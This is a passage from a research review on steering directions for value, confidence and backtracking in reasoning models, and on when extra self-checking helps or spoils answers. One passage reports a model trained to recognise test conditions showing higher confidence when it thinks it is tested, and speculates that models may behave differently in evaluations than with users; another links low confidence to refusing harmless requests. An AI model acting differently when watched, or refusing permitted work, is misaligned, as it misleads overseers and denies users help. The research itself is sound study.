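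The axes might also track different people's success. The stories describe someone else's work, whereas the value axis comes from the model's own turns in a game, so it might not respond to a stranger's trouble with a piano or a leaking pipe. However, task badness also rose as Qwen's own failures accumulated, so this can't be the whole explanation. Measuring both directions during the same failing runs would help. If value fell as badness rose, the two directions would reflect related states even though they are at right angles.

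A result about one of these directions can't yet be assumed to hold for the others, including the maze axis. Jiang and colleagues consider the maze axis related to theirs, and the two have similar effects on confidence and backtracking, but vectors can produce similar behaviour without pointing the same way. Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction, which also changes backtracking, is another candidate for the same underlying state.

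### Confidence from a favourite word

Training can shift the value axis by accident, whatever the axis represents. Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They trained 50 versions of Qwen, each to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. On average, the versions picked their word 88 percent of the time, up from 27 percent.

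The training included no mention of value or confidence, but afterwards the preferred word was the highest-value option in 36.2 percent of trials, up from 21 percent, which is close to chance. The increase appeared in 44 of the 50 versions. Value also rose in ordinary sentences containing the word, by about 25 times as much as for control words. Training ten versions to avoid a word had a smaller, opposite effect, with the avoided word being the lowest-value option in 27.3 percent of trials, up from 21.9 percent.

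Choosing a word and valuing it are only loosely linked. Even after training, when the models almost always chose the preferred word, another word had the highest value in nearly two thirds of trials. The increase in the preferred word's value appeared when the word was in the model's own response, but hardly at all when it was in the user's message. Raising the value of an option in the user's message didn't make the model choose it more often. The axis therefore seems to measure how well the model thinks its own response is going more than how much it likes a thing.

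The researchers then gave 20 of the trained versions the 225 programming problems and asked them to use their preferred word when naming functions and variables. The solutions had fewer lines, comments and type hints, as they did under high-value steering. Control words had little effect, and words that a model had learned to avoid produced longer, more heavily commented code.

Naming a variable "grapefruit" doesn't make its value more likely to be correct. If the shorter code does reflect higher confidence, the model has become more confident for a reason unrelated to whether its work is correct. Ordinary preference training could similarly raise a model's confidence when it uses phrases, formats or a tone that human raters like. The model might then check its work less after writing in a rewarded style, and more after reasoning that is sound but clumsily worded.

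Another possible explanation is that the model learned to associate the preferred word with short answers, and the avoided word with long ones, because its whole answer in the preference task is a single word. Using either word would then change the length of the code without changing the model's confidence. Training the preference on long, carefully explained answers would help separate this explanation from confidence. If the preferred word still made code terser, confidence would be the better explanation. The experiment measured only how much the models explained, so a more direct test would be to ask them how sure they were of their programs and to run the programs.

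One of the paper's examples suggests what could go wrong. The model has to write a program that calculates when the last of several ants will walk off a plank. With a control word, "candle", it explains in comments which ants fall off which end, and its formula is right as long as there are ants walking both ways. With its preferred word, "vase", it writes no comments and swaps the two directions. For a plank ten units long, with one ant a unit from the left end walking left and another a unit from the right end walking right, the correct answer is 1 and the program returns 9. In the paper's other preferred-word example both versions are wrong, so the difference here might be a coincidence.

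Two further experiments used training to change value. Fine-tuning Qwen on solved problems from a benchmark raised the value of reference answers to new questions from that benchmark, but not to questions from another one. The increase could be justified, since a model should be more confident about what it has practised. The experiment doesn't test whether value also rose for wrong answers in the practised domain, which would be a problem.

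The other experiment used a larger model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, that other researchers had trained to treat any mention of an invented company as a sign of being tested. Jiang and colleagues built a value axis for this model and found higher value before coding questions that came with a mention of the company. The original model showed almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the trained model may associate tests with reward, or that tests have clearer standards of success. If ordinary models do something similar, they could doubt themselves less in laboratory tests than with users.

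Training a model to judge its own answers doesn't make its confidence reliable in every domain. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains it tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one answer over the rest. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer in those domains would therefore be confident in it, so low confidence would not prompt it to check.

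### Low value on political questions

Jiang and colleagues also read the axis just before Qwen would begin its reply to each of 57,432 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare different models' answers. Among the quarter of prompts with the highest value, 33 percent asked the model to extract information from a supplied text, compared with none in the lowest quarter. Politically sensitive prompts were least common at high value, and "is Taiwan China?" and "is palestine a country?" were among the lowest-scoring examples.

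The base model, Qwen before it was trained to act as an assistant, showed almost none of these patterns. Post-training therefore seems to have made Qwen less confident about political questions. However, the researchers scored the base model with the axis they had built for the post-trained one, and it may fit the base model less well, which slightly weakens this conclusion.

The researchers generated no replies to these prompts, so the data don't show which ones Qwen would have refused or whether low value makes it refuse. The lowest-value examples include not only political questions but also requests for a synopsis of *Swan Lake* and for a paragraph about Strathaven, a town in Scotland, which Qwen has no obvious reason to decline. The common feature may be that these prompts are all short and open-ended, with no clear standard for a good answer.

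Even if Qwen does refuse more of the low-value prompts, low value may not be the cause. A model already about to decline a question may expect not to give the user what they asked for, and so have low value. Or post-training may have taught Qwen to avoid certain topics and, separately, to expect poor ratings on them. Raising value on political questions and counting the refusals would distinguish a direct effect from these possibilities, particularly if other meaningful vectors of the same length left the refusals unchanged. Steering did change refusal in the maze experiment, but with a different vector, and nobody has shown the same for the value axis.

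## Steering backtracking directly and through confidence

The maze and guessing-game experiments started with success and failure and found backtracking among the effects. Two studies from 2025 instead built directions from traces of a model backtracking. No punishment or distress was involved, yet steering with these directions could still make a model backtrack more, so extra backtracking is not in itself a sign of a negative state. A study from November 2026 steered with a direction for confidence, which is closer to a negative state, and counted how many answers the extra checking corrected and how many it made wrong.

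### Directions built from backtracking

Venhoff and colleagues collected reasoning traces on 500 tasks from small models trained to imitate R1. GPT-4o labelled each passage with what the model was doing, such as deducing, recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty or backtracking. The researchers then averaged the activations for each behaviour. They included the token just before each labelled passage because the model's output at that token determines whether it backtracks.

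To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector at each one would change the model's next-token predictions, and took the layer with the largest effect. They left out the earliest layers, where the vectors resembled particular words more than behaviours. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, the chosen layer was 12 for both backtracking and uncertainty.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models abandon their approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. Adding or subtracting the uncertainty vector had the same effect on how often they expressed uncertainty. The two vectors overlap moderately, which fits the fact that models often express doubt before changing course.

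This result rules out the possibility that backtracking is spread across too many features for a single direction to control, but it doesn't show what the vector represents. Passages of backtracking contain many words like "Wait", so the vector may partly work by making those words more likely. Venhoff and colleagues measured only how often each behaviour appeared, so their results don't show whether the extra backtracking made the answers better or worse.

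Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, dealt with the problem of wording by taking the vector from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence. This window is usually near the start of the previous sentence, before the model has written "Wait". Vectors from this window caused more backtracking than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself.

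They then built a second vector from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that DeepSeek had turned into the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B, as it processed the same traces. Although another model had written the traces, this vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the reasoning model's own vector and made the reasoning model backtrack about as much. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

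So the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and training on reasoning traces apparently linked the two. It is unclear what that something is. Ward and colleagues say in a summary of their work that they tested whether it was uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

Their controls rule out two simpler explanations. The base model's vector does not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers do, but they are less effective at causing backtracking. Steering with the average activation, with random noise, or with vectors for deduction and for restating the problem had much smaller effects, so the backtracking is not just a response to any change in the activations.

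With the noise added, the model still wrote coherently but used "Wait" more often. A slight rise in doubt under any steering vector, including the ones for punishment and low value, may therefore come from the disturbance alone.

The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking in ordinary traces. It is often active where the model doesn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it does. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals the model combines, which would explain why steering slightly along it has little effect.

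Counting "wait" and "hmm" is also a less reliable measure of backtracking under steering. GPT-4o classified 63 percent of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48 percent at the strongest setting checked. Some of the added "waits" may not mark any backtracking, like those in the looping trace from the maze experiment.

The base model's failure to backtrack may be specific to pairs in which the reasoning model learned to reason by imitation. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let a base model write the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they steered the base model toward the kind of step the reasoning model was about to take. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76 percent of the gap in mathematics scores between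 the base and reasoning models. For four models trained to imitate R1, it closed 11 percent of the gap, and for the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, it closed essentially none.

A small experiment on the same R1-Distill-Llama-8B did measure accuracy. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) searched 32,768 learned features of the model's activity for those that most raise or lower the probability of "wait". They steered with four of these features during the first 100 tokens on each of 100 mathematics problems. The unsteered model had solved 81 of the problems.

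Three of the features normally suppress "wait", and the model solved between 79 and 84 problems when steered with them. The fourth promotes "wait", and steering with it reduced the score to 61 and increased the median response length by 45 percent. This large loss comes from only one feature at one strength. It may reflect damage to the model more than too much checking, because strong steering with other features that promote "wait" quickly produced strings of "wait wait wait".

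### One answer, proposed many times

Cheng and colleagues studied the points in a trace where a model could stop. They define an answer proposal as a sentence that contains an answer and after which the model could plausibly finish within the next couple of sentences. For example, "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" is a proposal, but "Maybe the answer is 12" and "Let me make sure 12 is correct" are not.

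The researchers collected more than 9,000 traces from three open models with 32 billion parameters each: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and R1-Distill (a Qwen model trained to imitate R1). Another language model identified the proposals in the traces. It agreed fairly well with the researchers' labels but missed about a fifth of the proposals in mathematics traces, so the true counts are probably somewhat higher.

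| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Proposals in those traces | Proposals with two answers | Proposals with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 8.6 | 16.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.3% | 6.0 | 11.3 | 23.5 |
| R1-Distill | 87.6% | 4.7 | 11.2 | 16.7 |

The averages are about 87 percent and, counting all traces, about eight proposals. The models reasonably propose more often when they switch between answers, but they propose nearly as often on easy questions as on hard ones. When Olmo never changed its answer, it averaged 8.6 proposals on grade-school problems and 9.7 on AIME problems. R1-Distill made more on grade-school problems (6.2) than on AIME problems (4.7).

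Cheng and colleagues measured how close the model is to backtracking by the probability that the next word after a proposal is "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or something similar. They used this measure because such a word follows a proposal in the middle of a trace between 52 and 62 percent of the time, but follows the final proposal less than 2 percent of the time.

### Confidence changes backtracking, but not the reverse

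To measure confidence, the researchers interrupted the model after each proposal with the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. The half of the proposals with higher scores counted as high confidence and the rest as low. They recorded the activations h at the end of the interrupting sentence and subtracted:

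v_conf = (average h at high confidence) − (average h at low confidence)

For comparison, they built a commitment direction from activations at the end of the proposals themselves:

v_commit = (average h at final proposals) − (average h at mid-trace proposals)

They tested both on 500 new proposals per model, steering at a single token. Subtracting the confidence direction should make the model less sure, and subtracting the commitment direction should make it less ready to stop. This table shows the changes, with the effect of subtracting the direction before the slash and the effect of adding it after:

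| Model | Direction | Probability of a backtracking word (points) | Stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill | Confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill | Commitment | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

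The confidence direction changes backtracking about as much as the commitment direction does, although the researchers built it from a different question at a different point in the text. The commitment direction barely changes stated confidence. In some models, adding either direction raises confidence by a point or less because many scores are already close to 9. The confidence direction has a much larger effect on proposals that start with low confidence.

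The two directions are also almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. The words each makes more or less likely suggest that they represent different things. In Olmo, the low end of the confidence direction favours "questionable", "uncertain" and "unclear", and the high end favours "flawless" and "perfected". The low end of the commitment direction favours "However" and "But".

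A plausible explanation is that low confidence is one cause of backtracking, while the commitment direction acts later, on whether the model writes "But" or finishes. If so, making a model write "But" would not lower its confidence in its answer. This would also explain how a trace can contain a lot of backtracking language when the model has little doubt about its answer.

Two further tests support this. A direction built from high and low probabilities of a backtracking word changed that probability more than any other direction did, but had little effect on stated confidence. Cheng and colleagues also rebuilt the confidence direction from proposals matched for position in the trace, because models tend to grow more confident later in the trace. The matched version kept 89 percent of the effect on backtracking, so the direction doesn't just measure position.

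None of the comparison directions represents failure or distress, so the experiment doesn't show whether those states act through confidence. In *The Value Axis*, steering toward low value also increased backtracking, which suggests they might act through confidence.

Steering along the internal direction also has effects that changing the model's wording doesn't fully reproduce. When Qwen was about to finish, rewriting its last proposal as a hedge, such as "Perhaps the answer is X", raised the probability of a backtracking word from about 5 to 37 percent. Lowering confidence at a single token, with the text unchanged, raised it to about 61 percent. But adding a confident sentence after a mid-trace proposal ended the reasoning sooner than steering did in all three models.

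### Does induced doubt correct answers?

A single word is a limited measure, so Cheng and colleagues let the models continue from each proposal and steered every new token. Lowering confidence after mid-trace proposals added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 further proposals on average. Lowering it after final proposals added only 370 tokens, perhaps because less remained to reconsider.

The paper's appendix reports the effect on accuracy, which is a direct test of whether induced doubt helps. The counts below are averages over four runs from the same 500 proposals, and each steered continuation is compared with an unsteered one from the same point.

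| Model | Extra tokens after mid-trace proposals | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 3,472 | 7.25 | 6.25 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 2,183 | 7.5 | 11 | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill | 1,877 | 8 | 14 | −1.2 |

The thousands of extra tokens didn't improve the answers. The small losses may be chance, because rerunning the models without steering changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.8 points. The changes are also near zero partly because the researchers looked for steering strengths that kept accuracy close to normal. But even the largest gain from lowered confidence at any strength was only 0.4 points, in Olmo.

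Doubling the strength of doubt steering lowered Olmo's score by 5.2 points and Qwen's by 41.2, mostly because traces went unfinished. Steering Qwen too strongly toward confidence also lowered its score by 13.6 points, so some of the harm comes from strong steering in general.

A near-zero total could mean that the extra checks do nothing, or that they correct some answers and spoil about as many others. To separate these possibilities, Cheng and colleagues looked at questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Adding up their counts for the three models gives:

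| Confidence | Wrong proposals that ended right (of 744) | Right proposals that ended wrong (of 652) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 136 (18.3%) | 73 (11.2%) |
| Unsteered | 121 (16.3%) | 58 (8.9%) |
| Raised | 97 (13.0%) | 45 (6.9%) |

Lowering confidence corrected 15 more wrong answers but also made 15 more right answers wrong. This looks like a shift in the threshold for changing an answer. If we crudely treat a corrected answer as a hit and a right answer made wrong as a false alarm, the threshold c falls from 1.30 with raised confidence to 1.17 without steering and 1.06 with lowered confidence, while sensitivity (d′) is 0.36, 0.36 and 0.31. The less confident model changes its answers more readily but is no better at identifying which ones need changing. The differences are small and chance could account for some of them, although all three models shifted in the same direction on wrong proposals.

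Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of the proposals are wrong. Lower confidence should hurt a model more if it is usually right, because it has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones that it might change, but could help a model that is usually wrong.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) provides a second test, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model that solved only about 55 percent of the questions. To build the steering direction, Vitenko had one model translate activations into a written description, then edited the description so that it predicted a continued solution instead of doubt. Another model translated both versions back into activations, and the direction is the average difference between them over 35 points in a single trace. Adding it makes the reasoning model continue its solution, and subtracting it makes the model doubt more.

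Subtracting the direction at a quarter of the typical activation size raised the number of paragraphs that open with doubt from 28.7 to 53.2 per trace. Accuracy changed by −0.62 points (95 percent interval −3.50 to +2.25), so the added doubt produced no clear gain, even though the model had plenty of wrong answers to correct. At full strength, 55 percent of traces ran to the length limit and accuracy fell by 5 points.

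Inducing doubt through wording also gives mixed results. In *DoubtBench* (2026), adding self-doubt to an instruction to check changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.6 points in six models, with no consistent direction. In one of them, a Qwen model, adding self-doubt wording to a minimal request raised accuracy by 12.1 points. However, a plain instruction to check raised it by 15.0, and adding self-doubt to that instruction raised it by only another 0.6. An experiment that tested only the self-doubt wording could therefore credit doubt with the benefits of checking.

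### The cost of raising confidence

Cheng and colleagues found that removing doubt barely reduces accuracy, provided the model has already proposed an answer. Raising confidence after mid-trace proposals cut 1,323 tokens and 4.18 proposals on average. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points in Olmo and Qwen and not at all in R1-Distill.

In ordinary use nobody knows in advance where the proposals will come, so Cheng and colleagues also raised confidence from the first token, using a weak push. This shortened traces by 8 to 20 percent but lowered accuracy on some of the harder questions. Olmo's AIME score dropped from 80.8 to 75.8 percent. The researchers think confidence at the start makes a model commit too early to steps that the rest of its reasoning depends on.

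The AIME result is uncertain. The test has 30 problems with four attempts at each, so the drop amounts to six answers out of 120, and the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. The evidence is stronger for Olmo's average over all five question sets, which fell by 2.3 points with an interval that excludes zero. R1-Distill also lost between 2.1 and 7.8 points on OMEGA-500, another set of mathematics questions.

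Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering brought Olmo's AIME score back to 79.2 percent and cut its average loss to 0.7 points, but also halved the reduction in length, to 7.1 percent. The delay didn't help R1-Distill, whose AIME score was 63.3 percent without steering, 60.8 with immediate steering and 58.3 with the delay. On grade-school problems, the delay mostly means no steering, because the models usually finish well before 5,000 tokens.

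Vitenko's results show more clearly that the loss of accuracy depends on difficulty. Adding the direction that suppresses doubt removed 45.8 percent of the tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On MATH-500, the loss grew from nothing on the easiest of five levels to 8.2 points on the hardest. On competition problems, models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters lost between 3.2 and 7.0 points. Adding random directions at the same strength didn't shorten the traces and barely reduced accuracy, so the strength of the intervention doesn't explain the losses.

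Steering could avoid these accuracy losses if it removed only the useless checks. Vitenko tried to do this by building a direction only from doubts that arose when the answer was already right and left it right. This direction was almost identical to one built from doubts that had corrected a wrong answer (cosine similarity 0.98 to 0.99), and steering with it reduced accuracy about as much as steering with the original direction.

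A simple classifier on the model's activations could predict, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether a useful check was about to start. But when Vitenko used the classifier to switch off steering before those checks, accuracy was no better than when steering was switched off at random. A single direction for doubt apparently changes how readily a model checks, and any ability to choose the right moment must come from something else.

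### Stopping without confidence

Cheng and colleagues do not claim that their direction captures all of a model's confidence, which is probably too complex to be represented by a single direction in its activations. Models also stop for reasons other than confidence. Unsteered traces sometimes end in resignation, with the model committing to an answer it is still unsure of after a remark such as "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with X". High confidence may therefore be sufficient to end a trace, but not necessary.

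The length of a reasoning trace is an unreliable measure of doubt, because a model that expects to fail might keep checking its work or might give up early out of resignation. Only the checking would count as backtracking. A negative state could plausibly cause either, depending on how much the model has already written.

Without steering, the direction's link to stopping also differed between models. In Olmo and Qwen, activity along it was higher at proposals where the model stopped than at those where it went on, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. These correlations held when the final answer was wrong, whereas stated confidence then barely predicted whether the model would stop. In R1-Distill the correlation was zero, although higher activity still went with a lower probability of a backtracking word. Olmo and Qwen were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers,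 and Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether this strengthens the link between confidence and stopping.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) shows mathematically that, under its assumptions, a steering vector almost always moves a model into a state that no prompt could produce, which is a reason for caution about all steering experiments. Such a state need not be very unusual, since prompts reach only scattered points in the space of possible activations and even a tiny push would miss them. The correlations observed in Olmo and Qwen without steering are better evidence that the confidence direction matters in ordinary use.

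Low confidence might also explain some refusals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering changed how often models declined to answer. Changes in confidence accounted for 67 percent of the effect, and a shift in the models' policy on when to answer accounted for another 26 percent. Declining a question for lack of knowledge differs from refusing a harmless request, but the maze experiment's punishment vector could have increased refusals partly by lowering the model's confidence.

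Researchers could test this by building the punishment vector and the confidence direction in the same model, then removing the punishment vector's component along the confidence direction. If the remainder no longer caused backtracking or refusal, low confidence would be enough to explain both. If it still caused them, failure would have an effect separate from low confidence.

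## When another check improves an answer and when it spoils one

When Cheng and colleagues lowered three models' confidence, the models checked their work more, which corrected some wrong answers but spoiled about as many right ones. Unsteered models also re-check their work constantly, so their traces show what a check usually achieves.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p, and the model then checks it. Let c be the chance that the check corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. The check changes accuracy by

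gain = (1 − p)c − pb

Here are four invented cases, with the last three columns in percentage points:

| First answers right (p) | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 2% | 3.0 | 1.8 | +1.2 |
| 90% | 30% | 5% | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 2% | 15.0 | 1.0 | +14.0 |
| 50% | 30% | 5% | 15.0 | 2.5 | +12.5 |

Suppose a model's answers are right with probability p, and a check corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability b. The check breaks even when p = c/(b + c). If c is 30 percent, that is 94 percent when b is 2 percent and 86 percent when b is 5 percent. A model that is right 90 percent of the time therefore gains from the check at the lower b but loses at the higher one, because it has nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one it could correct. At 50 percent accuracy,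 the same rise in b hardly matters. The same habit can help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones, even if the model checks equally well on both.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits self-correction in the same way, into a "confidence level" (1 − b) and a "critique score" (c). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends this to repeated checks and assumes that both rates stay constant. Under that assumption, accuracy moves closer to the break-even point with each check, whether it starts above or below. With c at 30 percent and b at 5 percent, two checks raise an accuracy of 50 percent to 62.5 and then 70.6 percent, but lower an accuracy of 90 percent to 88.5 and then 87.5 percent.

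Checks also use tokens. If each check uses 500, each additional right answer requires about 42,000 tokens in the first row and about 3,600 in the third. A developer might reasonably skip the check in the first row even though it improves accuracy.

A model can do better by choosing which answers to check. Suppose it is 99 percent likely to be right on four fifths of the questions and 54 percent likely on the rest, for an average of 90 percent. If a check corrects 30 percent of wrong answers (c) and spoils 5 percent of right ones (b), checking everything lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but checking only the uncertain fifth raises it by 2.2. A negative state that arises on difficult questions could trigger these useful checks, while one that an experimenter imposes on every question would also trigger the harmful ones.

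### How often a check changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every proposed answer, and called the text between one proposal and the next a reflection. More than 90 percent of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. Corrections were rare partly because most answers were already right.

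Final answers were between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, so the checks helped on balance. They used between 17 and 48 percent of the tokens. Qwen3-8B gained 3.5 points and used 3,305 tokens of reflection per question, or about 94,000 tokens per additional correct answer.

Averaged over the eight models, reflection added 3.8 points on MATH-500, where 91 percent of first answers were right, and only 0.6 on the harder AIME 2024, where 73 percent were. If b and c were the same on both sets, the gain would have been larger on AIME, so the models must have corrected a much larger share of their errors on MATH-500. This is plausible, because a model that can't solve a problem often can't recognise a wrong solution either. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) similarly found that accuracy varied with trace length mainly on questions that a model solved only some of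 the time, and varied little on the easiest and hardest questions.

Some of the gain on MATH-500 may come from measurement error. Human raters rejected about 6 percent of the extracted answers, and a misread first answer looks like an error that the model later corrected. MATH-500 answers include fractions and formulas, which are easier to misread than AIME's whole-number answers. On AMC, another competition, 88 percent of first answers were right and reflection added only 0.6 points, so easy problems alone don't explain the larger gain on MATH-500.

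*REIN* (2026) tests a method for improving reflection and reports that reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0 percent) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9 percent), a net accuracy gain of 1.9 percentage points. At those rates, checking would lower accuracy if more than 92 percent of the drafts were right.

Later checks may be less useful than the first. *FoE* (2026) examined how models handled errors in the solutions they wrote after their first one. In 64.2 percent of cases the supposed correction changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and in another 31.1 percent the model refused to correct the error. If this is typical, c falls as the trace goes on, and the theory of repeated checks is too optimistic.

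### Removing the checks

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped three open models from writing "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "maybe" or about a dozen similar words, to test whether models need them. On three mathematics competitions, the models' traces became 13 to 31 percent shorter. Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons, and the changes ranged from −2.2 to +6.0 points. Small changes mean little, since a two-point drop on AIME is three answers out of 150.

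The ban did not stop the models from checking. In one example, Qwen3-32B re-examined its work at two points without using the banned words. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ban raises the threshold for self-reflection, so the models make fewer unnecessary checks. The ban worked less well on images, where one small model's scores fell by 1.8 to 7.3 points on four benchmarks. Skipping most of the reasoning was far worse than banning the words. It lowered QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 73.3 to 46.7 percent.

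*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised a similar list of words in a small model, which shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens with little loss of accuracy at any difficulty level. It also showed that inserting a single "wait" could make further ones about 100 times more likely. One doubt can therefore lead to more without any new reason for them, and this may have contributed to the looping trace in the maze experiment.

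A stricter intervention ends the reasoning as soon as the model proposes an answer. When Kang and colleagues did this to Qwen3-8B, the model used 29.9 percent fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent, with losses on all five problem sets. The model therefore benefited somewhat from its checks.

Stopping only when the model is already sure would be better. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict its final answer partway through a trace, and applied them to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe could often identify the answer long before the trace revealed it. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level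 science questions, the answer emerged more gradually.

In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90 percent confident from beginning to end. Backtracks, reconsiderations and sudden realisations together made up 2.0 percent of the steps in those traces and 4.5 percent in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps usually reflect real uncertainty. But these steps were still nearly half as common in the confident traces as in the others, so R1 only partly targets its checks at the answers that need them. The probe's confidence also did not consistently shift just before or after a reconsideration.

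### Forcing more checks

The opposite intervention keeps a model thinking when it would otherwise stop. *s1* (2025) introduced a method that suppresses the end-of-reasoning marker and adds the word "Wait". Its model reached 57 percent on AIME 2024 at the longest setting, though the gains from longer thinking eventually flattened.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeated this many times on three small models trained to imitate R1. The smallest model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980 tokens. The questions were the same at every length, so their difficulty can't explain the decline.

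If b and c were constant, accuracy would approach the break-even point without reversing direction. The rise and fall therefore suggests that later forced checks corrected a smaller share of wrong answers, spoiled a larger share of right ones, or both. Ghosal and colleagues also found that the model's answers became more varied. They got up to 22 percent higher accuracy by using the same number of tokens for several independent attempts and taking a majority vote.

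Ordinary checking may do less harm than these results suggest, because the experimenters added each "Wait" where the model would otherwise have stopped. Checks that the model starts itself are more likely to address a real problem.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, lengthened reasoning more gently, by asking models to use a larger budget, and looked for tasks where this would reduce accuracy. One task begins "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant puzzles about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned for longer. In its traces, the model often considered the simple answer and then returned to the puzzles. The drop makes sense, because a model that is nearly always right has almost nothing to gain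 from another check. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report that easy problems benefit from about 1,500 tokens of reasoning and hard ones from about 8,000. They forced a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 to stop or continue at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems. Accuracy peaked at 55.8 percent at 12,000 tokens and was 54.9 percent at 16,000.

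Their counts of changed answers are less reliable. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they report 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, which should lower accuracy, but their reported accuracy rises from 53.8 to 54.9 percent. The small decline in accuracy after 12,000 tokens is therefore better evidence than the much larger loss implied by the counts.

### Why long traces are often wrong

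Long traces are often less accurate than short ones, but this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Suppose eight of ten traces have the right answer after 2,000 tokens, and six of those eight then finish. Two of the remaining four are right, so accuracy among unfinished traces drops from 80 to 50 percent without any answer changing. If further reasoning corrects one of the wrong answers and makes none of the right ones wrong, accuracy among those four rises to 75 percent, which is still below the original 80 percent.

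In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) asked models for an answer every 512 tokens to separate the effect of further reasoning from the effect of finished traces leaving the sample. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished traces of a seven-billion-parameter model fell by 4.4 points. The traces that finished were mostly correct, and their leaving lowered accuracy by 24.4 points, while the traces that continued improved by 20.0 points. In all six models tested, the traces still running kept or improved their answers on average.

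Comparing several reasoning traces for the same question removes most of the effect of difficulty. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, using ten models and 16 traces per question. Shorter traces, and traces with a smaller share of reviewing, were usually more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where its traces with more reviewing tended to be more accurate.

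Even this comparison can't establish that review causes errors. A model that makes a mistake early has more to check, so the mistake could cause both the review and the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues therefore edited incorrect traces to remove abandoned attempts and let the models continue. Accuracy improved substantially, which suggests that failed attempts bias later reasoning. Checking itself may do less harm than the failed attempts left in the trace.

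*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* also shows that longer reasoning can correlate with errors without consistently causing them. When Gema and colleagues ranked five answers to the same logic puzzle by length, the longer ones were consistently less accurate. But asking for longer reasoning had mixed effects, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy recovered at the longest lengths. Gema and colleagues suggest that models allocate their reasoning badly. The longest traces may also come from attempts that had already gone wrong.

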